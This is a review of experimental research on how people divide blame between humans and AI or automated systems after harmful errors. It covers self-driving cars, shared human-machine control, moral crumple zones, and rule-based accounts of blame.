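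"Expect" can also mean either predict or require. A parent may predict that a teenager will come home late and still require them to be home by eleven. People might similarly predict that self-driving cars will make mistakes while insisting that they stay off the road until they make almost none. Franklin and colleagues consider a higher standard of this second kind a possible explanation, although they did not measure it.

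Liu and Du instead proposed that people blame automation more because the crashes it causes feel worse. Their participants reported more negative feeling after such crashes (*d* = 0.42). In an earlier field experiment by Liu's team, 300 people trusted a semi-automated car more and had fewer negative feelings about it after riding in it, according to the Society for Risk Analysis. If negative feeling increases blame, familiarity might reduce blame, but the experiment's reported results cover only trust and feelings.

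The later experiment by Chu and colleagues casts serious doubt on this explanation. Participants felt equally bad about both crashes but still blamed the machine more, and by a larger margin than in Liu and Du's experiment. Chu and colleagues accept that feelings cannot account for that difference in blame. *Blame Games*, a conference paper on errors by humans and AI, even reports stronger negative emotions towards human errors among people who see AI as having less "experience" (in this field, usually the capacity to feel) than humans. Bad feelings may add to blame in some cases, but people can blame the machine more even when they feel no worse about its error.

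People may also believe that every copy of a machine will repeat its error. The research on algorithm aversion found that people doubt machines' ability to learn from mistakes, and Longoni and colleagues found that people see algorithms as much alike. Someone who holds both beliefs would take one self-driving car's crash as a warning about thousands of cars, but would not judge other drivers by one human driver's crash. This would explain a harsh reaction, and it is arguably the most reasonable of the explanations. It also has the least direct evidence, since none of these experiments measured the belief and then checked whether it predicted blame.

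### Whether people are right to judge machines more harshly

Liu and Du call the difference in blame a bias, and the Society for Risk Analysis calls it an over-reaction. Chu and colleagues suggest that it could be reasonable scepticism about a new technology, a suitably higher standard for something without human limitations, or useful pressure on companies to improve.

The best argument for judging machines more harshly is that a single software fault can affect a whole fleet. If a fault made a car leave the road on one wet bend in every 100,000, a car that took ten wet bends a day would crash about once in 27 years. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would have a crash roughly every three days.

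This argument needs some care, because 3,000 human drivers who made the same mistake as often as the cars would crash just as frequently, and people do share weaknesses such as tiredness and phone use. But we learn more from the first crash when software causes it. If one car misjudges a bend because of its software, the others probably have the same fault, and the company can be expected to find and fix it. We learn little about the other 2,999 drivers when one person misjudges the bend. It is therefore reasonable to respond more urgently to the machine's crash, for instance by taking the fleet off wet roads for a week.

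However, an urgent response does not require more blame for the first crash. On the path model, the company's blame depends on whether it should and could have found the fault before anyone was hurt. If ordinary testing would have revealed the fault, the company deserves a great deal of blame. Otherwise, it deserves little for the first crash but much more for a second, because by then it knows about the fault. Participants in these experiments usually read about only one crash and learned nothing about the testing, so they had little basis for this distinction.

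The argument also leaves out that a correction can reach every car in a fleet at once, while each new generation of human drivers has to learn about wet bends again.

*Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rachlinski and Wistrich, found a similar tendency to blame machines in experiments with 967 trial judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich think some of this is justified, because a self-driving car crashes when a team of expert engineers has planned poorly, and people can fairly expect more of those engineers than of a human driver, who usually crashes through ordinary inattention. But the judges also rated an identical injury as more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused it. Rachlinski and Wistrich attribute this to an intuitive dislike of the new technology, and it is hard to see what else could explain it.

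The same objection applies to some of Liu and Du's results. Participants judged an equally severe crash to be worse when automation rather than a person caused it, and wanted the victim to receive more money. One could defend higher payments as a way to make companies more careful, but the extra money would then be a penalty for the company rather than compensation for the victim's loss.

People are less clearly wrong to hold a machine responsible for crashes that were legally somebody else's fault. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so they keep hitting it from behind. Each crash might count as the other driver's fault, but if the robotaxi has twice as many crashes as a human driver, twice as many people get hurt. *The AV Blame Game* (2022) gives the example of a car coming the wrong way down the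 road. An automated vehicle that stays in its lane has the right of way, but pulling over might avoid the crash or at least make it less severe.

In cases like these, the imagined human driver described by De Freitas and colleagues may be a fair comparison. A competent person would often pull over, and a vehicle that does not is worse in that respect, whatever the traffic code says. The comparison is unfair when no one could have done anything, as when a truck hits a car waiting in a queue. People who imagine a heroic escape there are blaming the machine for failing to do what no human would have managed.

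Being too strict or too lenient with self-driving cars can lead to deaths. Rachlinski and Wistrich worry that hostile judges will delay vehicles that may turn out to be safer than human drivers. Liu and Du fear that allowing the cars on the road before they are safe enough would cause crashes that put people off the technology, which would also delay it.

### Stories with only one culprit

Some researchers have found the opposite. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation that had made the same decision. Gall and Stanton cite another experiment in which people held an automated vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. The evidence for harsher blame is strongest for cars and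 may not extend to every decision a machine makes.

A more basic objection is that most of these experiments compare separate incidents. The car in Liu and Du's study had both a human and an automated system on board, but each news report named only one of them as the cause of the crash. In the experiments by Franklin and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues, the self-driving cars had no overseer who also made a mistake. None of these participants had to divide blame between a machine and a human who had both failed.

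An overseer might change the result completely. When nobody supervises the machine, people can imagine a human who would have prevented the harm, and this counts against the machine. In the emergency department, the nurse could have prevented the harm, but she saw the ranking and left it alone, so the expectation that a person would have caught the error counts against her instead. When Awad and colleagues described crashes in which the human and the machine sharing a car both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

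## The view that the human working with the machine takes the blame

The experiments on cars with two drivers are the main evidence that people judge a machine more leniently when it shared control with a human. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five of them. People were more lenient toward the machine only in dual-error cases, in which both the machine and the human made a mistake.

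### Cars with two drivers

Each shared car in these stories has a primary driver and a secondary driver, who watches and steps in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a human or a machine. One of the four combinations resembles Tesla's Autopilot, where the machine drives and the human monitors it, and another resembles Toyota's Guardian, where the human drives and the machine can override them.

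The car always kills a pedestrian, and it can happen in two ways:

- In a *bad intervention*, the primary driver correctly stays on course, but the secondary driver takes over and steers into the pedestrian. Only the secondary driver has made a mistake.
- In a *missed intervention*, the primary driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to swerve. Both have made a mistake.

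In the first experiment, 786 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. After a bad intervention, the driver who had made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the one who had not. Humans scored only about 2 points higher than machines, a difference that could be due to chance.

After a missed intervention, however, human drivers scored about 17 points higher than machine drivers. The gap was almost the same in the second experiment. The table shows how the machine's rating changed depending on who or what it was working with, although it behaved the same way in every row for a given experiment.

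| Experiment | Machine's role in the missed intervention | Other driver | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Primary | Machine | 68.0 |
| First | Primary | Human | 57.2 |
| First | Secondary | Machine | 68.0 |
| First | Secondary | Human | 53.4 |
| Second | Only driver | None | 75.6 |
| Second | Primary | Human | 59.5 |
| Second | Secondary | Human | 48.5 |

Participants rated each driver on a separate scale, so they could blame the human without lowering their rating of the machine's blame. Awad and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from reduced blame for the machine.

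People also blamed the machine less than the human when the human was driving and the machine should have stepped in, so the overseer's position as the last one who could have prevented the death doesn't fully explain the result. These findings suggest that if the nurse had ranked the man with chest pain too low and the AI had failed to correct her, people would still have blamed her more than the AI.

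The gap was much smaller in some of the later experiments. The third used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and humans scored less than 4 points higher than machines. The fourth and fifth described missed interventions in realistic newspaper articles. Among 375 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the gap was about 11 points. Among 2,000 people whom the polling company YouGov had selected to represent the American population, the gap was 2.6 points, with the machine at about 67 and the human at about 69.

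Since the last two experiments used the same articles, the difference between their results probably comes from who took part. The people in the first two experiments had a median age of 32 or 33, compared with 49 in the YouGov sample. Awad and colleagues count the YouGov result as a replication, and 33 of the 40 demographic groups they examined did blame the human more. But a gap of 2.6 points is too small to show the human taking the blame for the machine. The YouGov experiment also did not include a car driven by a machine alone, so it could not test whether a human's presence lowers the machine's rating among the general public.

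### Loan errors that nobody can trace

Participants in the car experiments knew what each driver had done wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues left this unclear in four experiments with 1,801 people. In each story, a bank's internal investigation finds that a team of two made a mistake with loans, but nothing indicates which member was at fault. The first member is human, and the second is either an AI or another human. Participants divided responsibility between the two with a slider, and the table shows the first member's average share out of 100.

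| Mistake | Person judged | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first experiment) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client finances (second) | An employee | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (second) | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients could not afford (third) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (fourth) | An employee named Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
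| Discrimination (fourth) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The paper prints two different averages for the falsified finances, so the increase there is either 13 or 14 points.

The rows in which participants judged themselves are the most surprising. Participants took less than half of the responsibility when their teammate was human, but more than that when it was an AI, although the story gave them no reason to think they had done anything wrong. This is surprising because people usually like to shift blame away from themselves, and an AI looks like a convenient scapegoat, since it can't argue back.

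However, participants in the first experiment still gave the AI slightly more than half as much responsibility as they gave the human. Opinions also varied far more when the teammate was an AI. For the falsified finances, the standard deviation was about 23 points with an AI and 11 with a second employee. The middle of the slider is the obvious answer for two interchangeable employees, but people disagree when one of them is an AI. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants put more responsibility on the AI than on the human.

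The slider also did not let participants blame the bank or the company that supplied the AI. Participants who thought that the bank had bought a bad system may have moved the slider towards the employee as the closest option to the bank. Because the slider divided a fixed total, the human's larger share could also reflect leniency towards the AI rather than extra blame for the human. The car experiments, which used separate scales, suggest that at least some of it does.

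Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their predictions and analyses before collecting the data. This gives researchers more freedom to choose the analysis with the best result. This is a modest concern here, because the effect appeared in all four experiments and was strong in the last three. But all the stories were about bank loans, so it is less clear whether the effect would be as large in a hospital.

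### Perceived autonomy

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because an AI seems less autonomous. An AI works within limits that others have set, so people see its human teammate as the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision.

In the second experiment, participants also rated the two teammates' relative autonomy. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate factor:

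total effect = effect through autonomy + remaining effect

12.15 points = 5.33 points + 6.82 points

The 5.33 points are the product of two estimates. Having an AI as a teammate raised the human's perceived relative autonomy by about 17.6 points, and each extra point of autonomy was associated with about 0.3 points more responsibility. Perceived autonomy therefore accounts for about 44% of the effect.

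Even the 44% is uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Some may have blamed the human first and then rated the human as more autonomous to justify it. Spellman described this kind of back-and-forth between blame and cause.

Two other explanations had less support. Participants did not feel that working with an AI threatened their self-worth, so a need to prove that they still mattered does not explain why they took responsibility. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, for example that it was less able to tell right from wrong. But how much of a mind they thought their teammate had did not predict how they divided responsibility.

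If autonomy matters, an AI that makes more of its own choices should get more of the blame, and another result from Carro and Lagnado supports this. When the user ordered the AI to hack bank accounts, participants put most of the blame on the user. In other versions of the story, one party told the other only to make money, and the second party came up with the hacking. Participants then put more blame on whoever did the hacking, whether human or AI. People may therefore become less lenient towards AI systems as they start to choose their own methods.

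### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that operators who take the blame for systems they barely control protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. This claim goes further than the experimental findings because it means the blame is misplaced.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure the plane's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so it disconnected and left the pilots to fly the plane. The flight computer normally overrides moves that could make the plane stall, but it stopped doing that too.

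One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up. When the stall warning sounded, he kept pulling, although the way out of a stall is to point the nose down. The other pilot tried to push the nose down, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The warning then became misleading. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

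French investigators listed the crew's responses among the causes, along with their training and the feedback from the plane's systems. According to Elish, American news coverage focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes on this model. It had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish also identifies certification rules as one cause of pilots being blamed. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under this definition, an autopilot has not malfunctioned if it hands over in the middle of a storm to pilots who have spent most of their careers watching it fly, so the pilots are the only part of the system that can have failed.

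The pilots of Flight 447 did make a terrible mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall. They therefore deserved some blame, though how much depends on how far the cockpit's design excuses them. Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage. It shows that operators can absorb blame in this way, but not how often they do.

In May 2026, after she wrote about the case, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as reported in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding that they had been imprudent but that there was no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in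 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies have denied the charges throughout, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) said the legal battle was expected to continue.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly soon after a highly publicised accident, when journalists have to explain it before the inquiries are complete, so the conviction does not refute her view. But it shows that official blame can move from the operators to the companies, although in this case that took 17 years. By then, many people who read the first headlines had probably stopped following the case.

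### Drivers who were in no state to take over

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested Elish's claim that people blame operators for things they could hardly control. The participants were 238 licensed drivers. In the study's story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then encounters a situation it does not recognise and signals the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

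The researchers varied what Robyn had been doing. In one version, Robyn was paying full attention to the road. In the others, Robyn was choosing a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news on the car's screen or daydreaming about a holiday. Long periods of supervision make people drift off in these ways, whether or not they mean to.

Participants rated Robyn's ability to take control and then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They held Robyn by far the most responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility rating was about 56 points lower than Robyn's, and the car's was about 65 points lower than Robyn's.

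Participants understood that a distracted Robyn was less able to take over, but their ratings of Robyn's ability had no detectable relationship with their ratings of Robyn's responsibility. They also did not shift any responsibility to the car or the manufacturer when Robyn was less able to act. They judged Robyn about as harshly for a wandering mind as for deliberately using the screen.

The path model does not easily explain this, because it predicts less blame for people who lacked the capacity to prevent a harm. Participants may have been thinking of an earlier moment, when Robyn could still have chosen to concentrate. We blame a drunk driver in this way for a crash he was too drunk to avoid. Many participants wrote that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and should have known from the manual what it required, which fits this explanation. The explanation fits the day-dreamer less well,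 because nobody decides to let their mind wander. It does not fit the attentive Robyn at all, though participants may have assumed that an attentive driver had enough time to react.

The wording of the question probably raised Robyn's ratings too. Beckers and colleagues asked who was "responsible" and deliberately left the word broad. Lima and colleagues showed with bail decisions that people can use the word to mean that something was a person's job, and watching the road was certainly Robyn's job.

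Lack of experience may also have played a part. Most participants had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car, and the researchers did not tell them how poorly people supervise automation over long periods. The few who mentioned this limit in their comments held Robyn less responsible. This suggests that better information could change people's minds, but the researchers did not test this.

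People judge the users of other AI systems in a similar way. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) reports interviews about scenarios in which an AI behaves badly towards someone. The participants agreed that the AI had behaved badly, but in every scenario they also found fault with the person. Some asked why the person kept arguing with the AI instead of walking away or switching to another one. Experienced users often blamed the person for writing a poor prompt.

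### When the machine's fault is clear

The car experiments show that this leniency towards machines persists even when people know the machine was at fault. In a missed intervention, the story makes the machine's mistake as plain as the human's, and people still blamed the machine less. People put most of the blame on the machine only when the human had done nothing wrong, as when a car like Toyota's overrides a careful driver and steers into a pedestrian.

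A real example is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed a certain series of commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error, as if it had delivered nothing. The technician would then give the dose again. *The New York Times* attributed the accidents to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and victims sued the manufacturer.

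Elish uses this case to show where moral crumple zones do not form. The technicians could learn that something was wrong only from patients who said they felt pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, so journalists never had only the technicians to write about.

In 1979, a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania let cooling water drain out of the reactor. The control room did not show the operators how much water was left in the reactor core, and they concluded that there was too much. They switched off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

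A badly designed system gave both the technicians and the operators bad information, but the operators knew they were in an emergency and did something that made it worse. People seem to excuse a human who had no sign of trouble, and to be much less forgiving of one who had some sign and misread it. The nurse in the emergency department is more like the operators, because she had a man with chest pain in front of her. If the AI had hidden him from her list, most of the blame would probably have gone to the AI and the people who built it.

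People can also blame the AI instead of the human. In a 2020 experiment by Hohenstein and Jung, people chatted with a partner while an AI assisted them. When the conversation broke down, they blamed the AI and kept trusting their partner. *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) cites this as a case of the AI serving as the moral crumple zone. Perhaps people are more willing to blame the machine when they have to get along with the human than when the human is a stranger in a news story.

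### Blame for the people behind the machine

People may blame a human other than the one operating the machine. Qiao and colleagues gave 298 people a story about a patient who seeks help with her mental health and harms herself a few hours later. In one version she uses an AI therapist, and in the other she calls a helpline and talks to a man named Ben. A clinician named Carol recommended the service, and Alex either designed the AI or trained Ben.

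When Ben was uncaring, participants blamed him much more than Alex or Carol. When the AI was just as uncaring, they did not blame it significantly more than either of them. Participants blamed the AI about as much as Ben for the same behaviour, but they assigned more total blame across the three parties in the AI version. Replacing Ben with an AI therefore seems to have increased the blame on Alex and Carol without reducing the blame on the therapist.

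The pattern was weaker when the therapist followed a script and was neither warm nor cold. Participants then saw Ben as more of a cause than Alex, but did not blame him significantly more. Only about 50 people read each version of the story, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and its designer.

Some participants explained that a computer program cannot be guilty of anything. Others thought the founder should have trained the software better before offering it to vulnerable people. A trainer can plausibly say that Ben ignored his training, but a designer would find it harder to say this about software. However, neither Alex nor Carol was supervising the conversation, so this experiment cannot show how people would divide the blame if an overseer had been watching and failed to step in.

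### Whether the company pays less

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when a human driver has also made a mistake. Their participants rated the carmaker about as leniently as the car. A company that expects the driver to take much of the blame has less reason to make its cars safer.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that a court awards a victim $10 million, and that the company and the driver each pay in proportion to their blame ratings. The company would pay $5 million if the ratings were equal, about $4.3 million with the ratings from the second car experiment, and about $4.9 million with those from the YouGov sample. The saving is substantial with the first set of ratings but negligible with the second, which comes from the more representative sample.

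None of these participants awarded money, and real payments do not follow blame so closely. In 2025, a Florida jury put most of the fault on a driver but still made Tesla pay a very large sum.

Whether a company gains from blaming the human also depends on who employs that person. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work. If a jury blamed the nurse for most of the man's death, the company that supplied the triage AI might pay less, but the hospital would normally have to cover her share. Blaming her would not save the hospital money, although it might protect its reputation. Someone driving their own car has no employer to pay for them, so a carmaker has more to gain when the public blames the driver.

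The concern about carmakers has a precedent. Awad and colleagues point out that until the 1960s, American manufacturers were largely free from liability when people were hurt inside their cars, because crashes counted as the driver's fault. It took new laws to make them design cars that protect people in a crash, whoever caused it.

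## The view that blame follows the broken rule, not the kind of agent

The first two views hold that people are harsher on one kind of agent, either the machine or the human working with it. A third view is that people mostly blame whoever broke a rule, and blame a machine about as much as a person for breaking the same one. The main evidence is three studies by Meier and colleagues, with 628 participants in total.

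### Humans and machines acting independently

The stories in these studies came from driving, medicine and the military. A human and a machine acted independently, and neither supervised the other. Some agents followed the relevant norm and others violated it. In the first two studies, participants blamed the violators more, and the increase did not differ between humans and machines.

Suppose the triage AI and the nurse had each assessed the man with chest pain without seeing the other's ranking. Hospital rules require a heart tracing for anyone with chest pain, and only one of the two skips it. If Meier and colleagues are right, that one gets most of the blame, and it matters little whether it is the nurse or the AI.

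In the third study, blaming one agent made people blame the other less, again regardless of which was human. People would therefore be more lenient towards the AI if the nurse had been plainly careless, and towards the nurse if the AI had been plainly faulty.

The finding of no difference between humans and machines is weaker than it sounds, because the three studies averaged only about 210 participants each. A study that compared two groups of 105 would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Liu and Du found for cars. That chance is higher if each participant judges several stories, but the study could still miss a modest difference.

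Research on human agents alone supports the idea that blame depends on rules. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter and colleagues, 2014) described two people, Alice and Zoe, who log in at the same time, with a bad result. When neither had broken a rule, participants rated them close to zero on a scale from −3 (extremely blameworthy) to 3 (extremely praiseworthy).

People even tend to blame inanimate objects that don't do what they are supposed to. In a well-known philosophical example, a machine short-circuits because a red wire touches its battery at the same time as a black wire, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Justin Sytsma ran five studies of this case with 1,393 people, who tended to hold the offending part responsible and to blame it. Sytsma argues that they meant this in the broad sense that the part had not done what it should, and were not accusing it of moral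 wrongdoing.

This is a problem for Meier and colleagues' conclusion that people hold autonomous machines to the same moral standards as humans. A participant who gives a nurse and an AI the same rating may think that the nurse did something wrong and that the AI malfunctioned.

### Swapping the roles

Carro and Lagnado had a human and an AI trade roles in their story about hacking bank accounts, a direct way to separate the effect of the broken rule from the effect of the kind of agent. The table shows average blame out of 100 for each role.

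| Role in the story | Human in this role | AI in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Was told only to make money, and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |
| Told the other to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Was told to hack, and did | 87 | 47 |

When only one party had chosen the crime, that party got more blame, as the rule-based view predicts. When both knowingly took part, the human got more blame, whichever role the human had.

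However, the human got at least 20 points more than the AI in every row. In stories with one culprit, the broken rule determined who got more blame, but the kind of agent still affected how much. The crimes were also deliberate, and people may judge a lapse of attention differently.

Carro and Lagnado's results also complicate the finding that blame for one agent reduces blame for the other. When they added a developer who had neglected safety, participants blamed the human user less but hardly changed their rating of the AI, so blame seemed to shift only between the humans.

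### When people learn the facts

People who read about a crash in the news often have to guess whether anyone broke a rule. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested how people assign blame when they know. The 2,647 participants played an investigator looking into a collision at a busy intersection. The car under investigation was either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car.

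The first description was deliberately vague, and participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64 against 60 out of 100). They then learned whether the driver had wanted the crash, caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it, and had tried to prevent it. Average blame then rose to about 73 and no longer differed between the taxi driver and the car.

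This suggests that part of the extra blame for machines comes from what people assume when they know little. It also fits the rule-based view, because people who had the facts relied on them. For example, they blamed both kinds of driver less for a crash the driver had tried to prevent.

The facts did not affect blame equally for the human and the car, though. Acting intentionally added about 12 points of blame for the human and 6 for the car, perhaps because people doubt that a car can intend anything. Drivers who could not have prevented the crash got about 5 points more blame than those who could have, which contradicts the path model.

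The equal blame ratings for the self-driving car and the human driver also leave out their companies. Participants gave the company behind the self-driving car 68 points, compared with 35 for the taxi driver's company.

### Responsibility in the pooled studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people respond to artificial and human partners who perform equally well, and pooled 468 effect sizes from 146 of them. People attributed less agency and less responsibility to the artificial partners, which seems to contradict the idea that the kind of agent doesn't matter.

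Of the review's 23 measures, only responsibility attribution directly concerns blame, and it covers both credit and blame for an outcome. Agency attribution, or judging that something can act intentionally, is indirectly relevant because people may think that something without this capacity is not a proper target of blame. Most of the review covers other topics, such as how likeable people found their partner and how much money they shared in a game.

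| Measure | Studies | Average effect | Variation due to real differences between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 12 | −0.51 | 82% |
| Agency | 11 | −0.71 | 95% |

The effects are on a scale similar to *d*, and negative numbers mean less for the artificial partner. The last column shows that results vary widely, so the average is a poor guide to any single situation.

Some of this variation depends on whether people imagined the interaction or took part in one. The responsibility effect was −0.63 in nine online studies where people imagined an interaction, and −0.19 in three laboratory studies where they interacted with a partner. The laboratory result could be due to chance, but three studies are too few to show that the effect disappears in real interactions. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), by Kawai and colleagues, also found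 no significant difference in how much responsibility people gave to a human, a robot or a computer partner.

The pooled result provides little evidence about the public, because Zhou and colleagues left out observers and included only studies in which participants took part in the interaction or imagined doing so. It also combines credit with blame, so someone who gives a machine little credit for a success lowers the average just as much as someone who excuses its failure. The result fits best with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people take more responsibility themselves when their teammate is an AI.

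### Machines that seem more human

People can agree that a machine did wrong and still blame it less. In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants thought a risky decision was almost equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot made it, but they blamed the robot less when harm followed. They seem to have judged all three by the same rule but hesitated to blame a robot for breaking it.

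If this hesitation comes from doubt that machines have minds, people should blame a machine more when it seems to have one. Joo (2024) tested this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* with stories that drew on real incidents. In one, in 2020, Stanford Medical Center put only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians on its list for early COVID-19 vaccines, but included some administrators and remote workers. Its leaders blamed "very complex algorithms".

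Joo's second study, with 163 people, is a good test of the rule-based view. Some participants read about a plain AI program that had put the vaccine list together or censored important news. Others read about an AI with a name, an age and hobbies. In the vaccine story, it was a tall 30-year-old who had a dog and liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. These details don't affect whether the vaccine list was fair, but people blamed the AI with a personality about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale.

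Joo also expected people to blame the humans behind the AI less, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In the second study, where participants rated each party separately, nobody else's blame fell significantly. In the other two studies, where participants had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties, the company's share fell significantly but the programmers' did not.

In the first study, 180 people read about AI systems without added personalities and rated how much of a mind each one had on a seven-point scale. Each extra point went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company, though this was only a correlation. In the second study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. They gave the AI a larger share of the responsibility, and the company a smaller one, when the AI was described as being called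 Tony and playing the guitar. Both results only just passed a one-sided statistical test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither would have passed the usual two-sided test.

The company's blame fell only when the shares of blame had to total 100%, so a company probably could not escape much blame by giving its AI a friendly personality. The AI also received less blame than the humans throughout.

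Other research on human-like machines has produced mixed findings. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and concluded that human-like behaviour makes people more likely to see a machine as a moral agent. However, Gall and Stanton found that people blamed human-like teammates less when those teammates had a low rank. Low rank may draw some sympathy that human-like details, such as a name and a hobby, do not produce on their own.

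### Sorting the experiments

The results for and against each view look more consistent when we sort the experiments by what they compared. Nguyen and colleagues likewise point out that whether humans or machines get more blame depends on the comparison. In the table, "separate incidents" means that one group judged a machine's error and another a human's.

| Study | Comparison | Was the fault clear? | Did a human have to supervise? | Who got more blame |
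|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | Separate incidents | Yes | No | Machine |
| Liu and Du | Separate incidents | Yes | Yes, but each story had one culprit | Machine |
| Chu and colleagues | Separate incidents | Yes, mostly bad luck | No | Machine |
| Zhang and colleagues, illegal manoeuvres | Separate incidents | Yes | No | Machine |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Separate incidents | Vague, then clear | No | Machine slightly, then neither |
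| *Guilty Artificial Minds*, harmful outcomes | Separate incidents | Yes | No | Human |
| Qiao and colleagues | Separate incidents | Yes | No | Neither |
| Awad and colleagues, both drivers at fault | Same incident | Yes | In some versions | Human |
| Beckers and colleagues | Same incident | Yes | Yes | Human |
| Carro and Lagnado | Same incident | Yes | No | The culprit, or the human if both were |
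| Meier and colleagues | Same incident | Yes | No | Whoever broke the rule |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Same human, different partners | No | No | Human, more so with an AI partner |

The best-known conflict, between the findings of Franklin and colleagues and those of Awad and colleagues, arises largely because only Awad and colleagues had participants judge a human and a machine in the same incident. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), which studied blame for authorities and their subordinates, suggests why this difference could matter. Harm makes people look for someone to blame, and they may blame a machine more readily when the story includes no human they could blame instead.

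The findings of Nyilasy and colleagues and Meier and colleagues may not conflict either. The bank's investigators could not tell who had made the mistake, so participants could not base their judgment on a broken rule. They relied instead on their beliefs about humans and AI, and many blamed the human. People need such beliefs less when they know who made the mistake.

A duty to supervise explains some of the remaining cases. An overseer who lets a machine's error through has broken that duty, so blaming her is consistent with the rule-based view. This applies to both Robyn, the driver who failed to take over, and the nurse who saw the ranking and did not change it. The machine's error and the human's lapse broke different rules, and people may think the rule the human broke mattered more.

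The rule-based view does not explain why people often seem to be harsher on the human when both the human and the machine have clearly broken a rule. Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the human more even when the machine was the one supposed to step in, and Carro and Lagnado's participants did so when both parties had taken part in the crime.

The experiments on separate incidents also still disagree with one another. Most of them made the fault clear and had no overseer, yet some found more blame for the machine, some more for the human, and some no difference. The subject may matter, since the experiments that found more blame for the machine were all about vehicles. But Stojilović and colleagues also studied a car crash, and the difference in blame they found disappeared once people had the facts.

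Chu and colleagues' experiment and *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* both suggest that people sometimes assign blame when nobody has broken a rule. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, which reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, participants held the occupants of driverless cars responsible for crashes they could not control. Alice and Zoe got almost no blame in a comparable position. Automation seems to lead people to look for fault where they would otherwise attribute the outcome to bad luck.

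### Different standards for humans and machines

The most serious objection to the rule-based view is that people may expect different things of humans and machines. Suppose they require a nurse to spot 90 of every 100 heart attacks and a triage AI to spot 98. If both spot 94, only the AI has fallen short, so people will blame only the AI, although they applied the same principle to both and the two performed equally well.

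In one of Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 152 people read about vehicles that illegally crossed solid double white lines. They blamed the automated system more than a human (4.5 out of 10, against 3.9). The researchers suggest that people think of computers as rule-followers and so judge them more harshly for breaking a rule.

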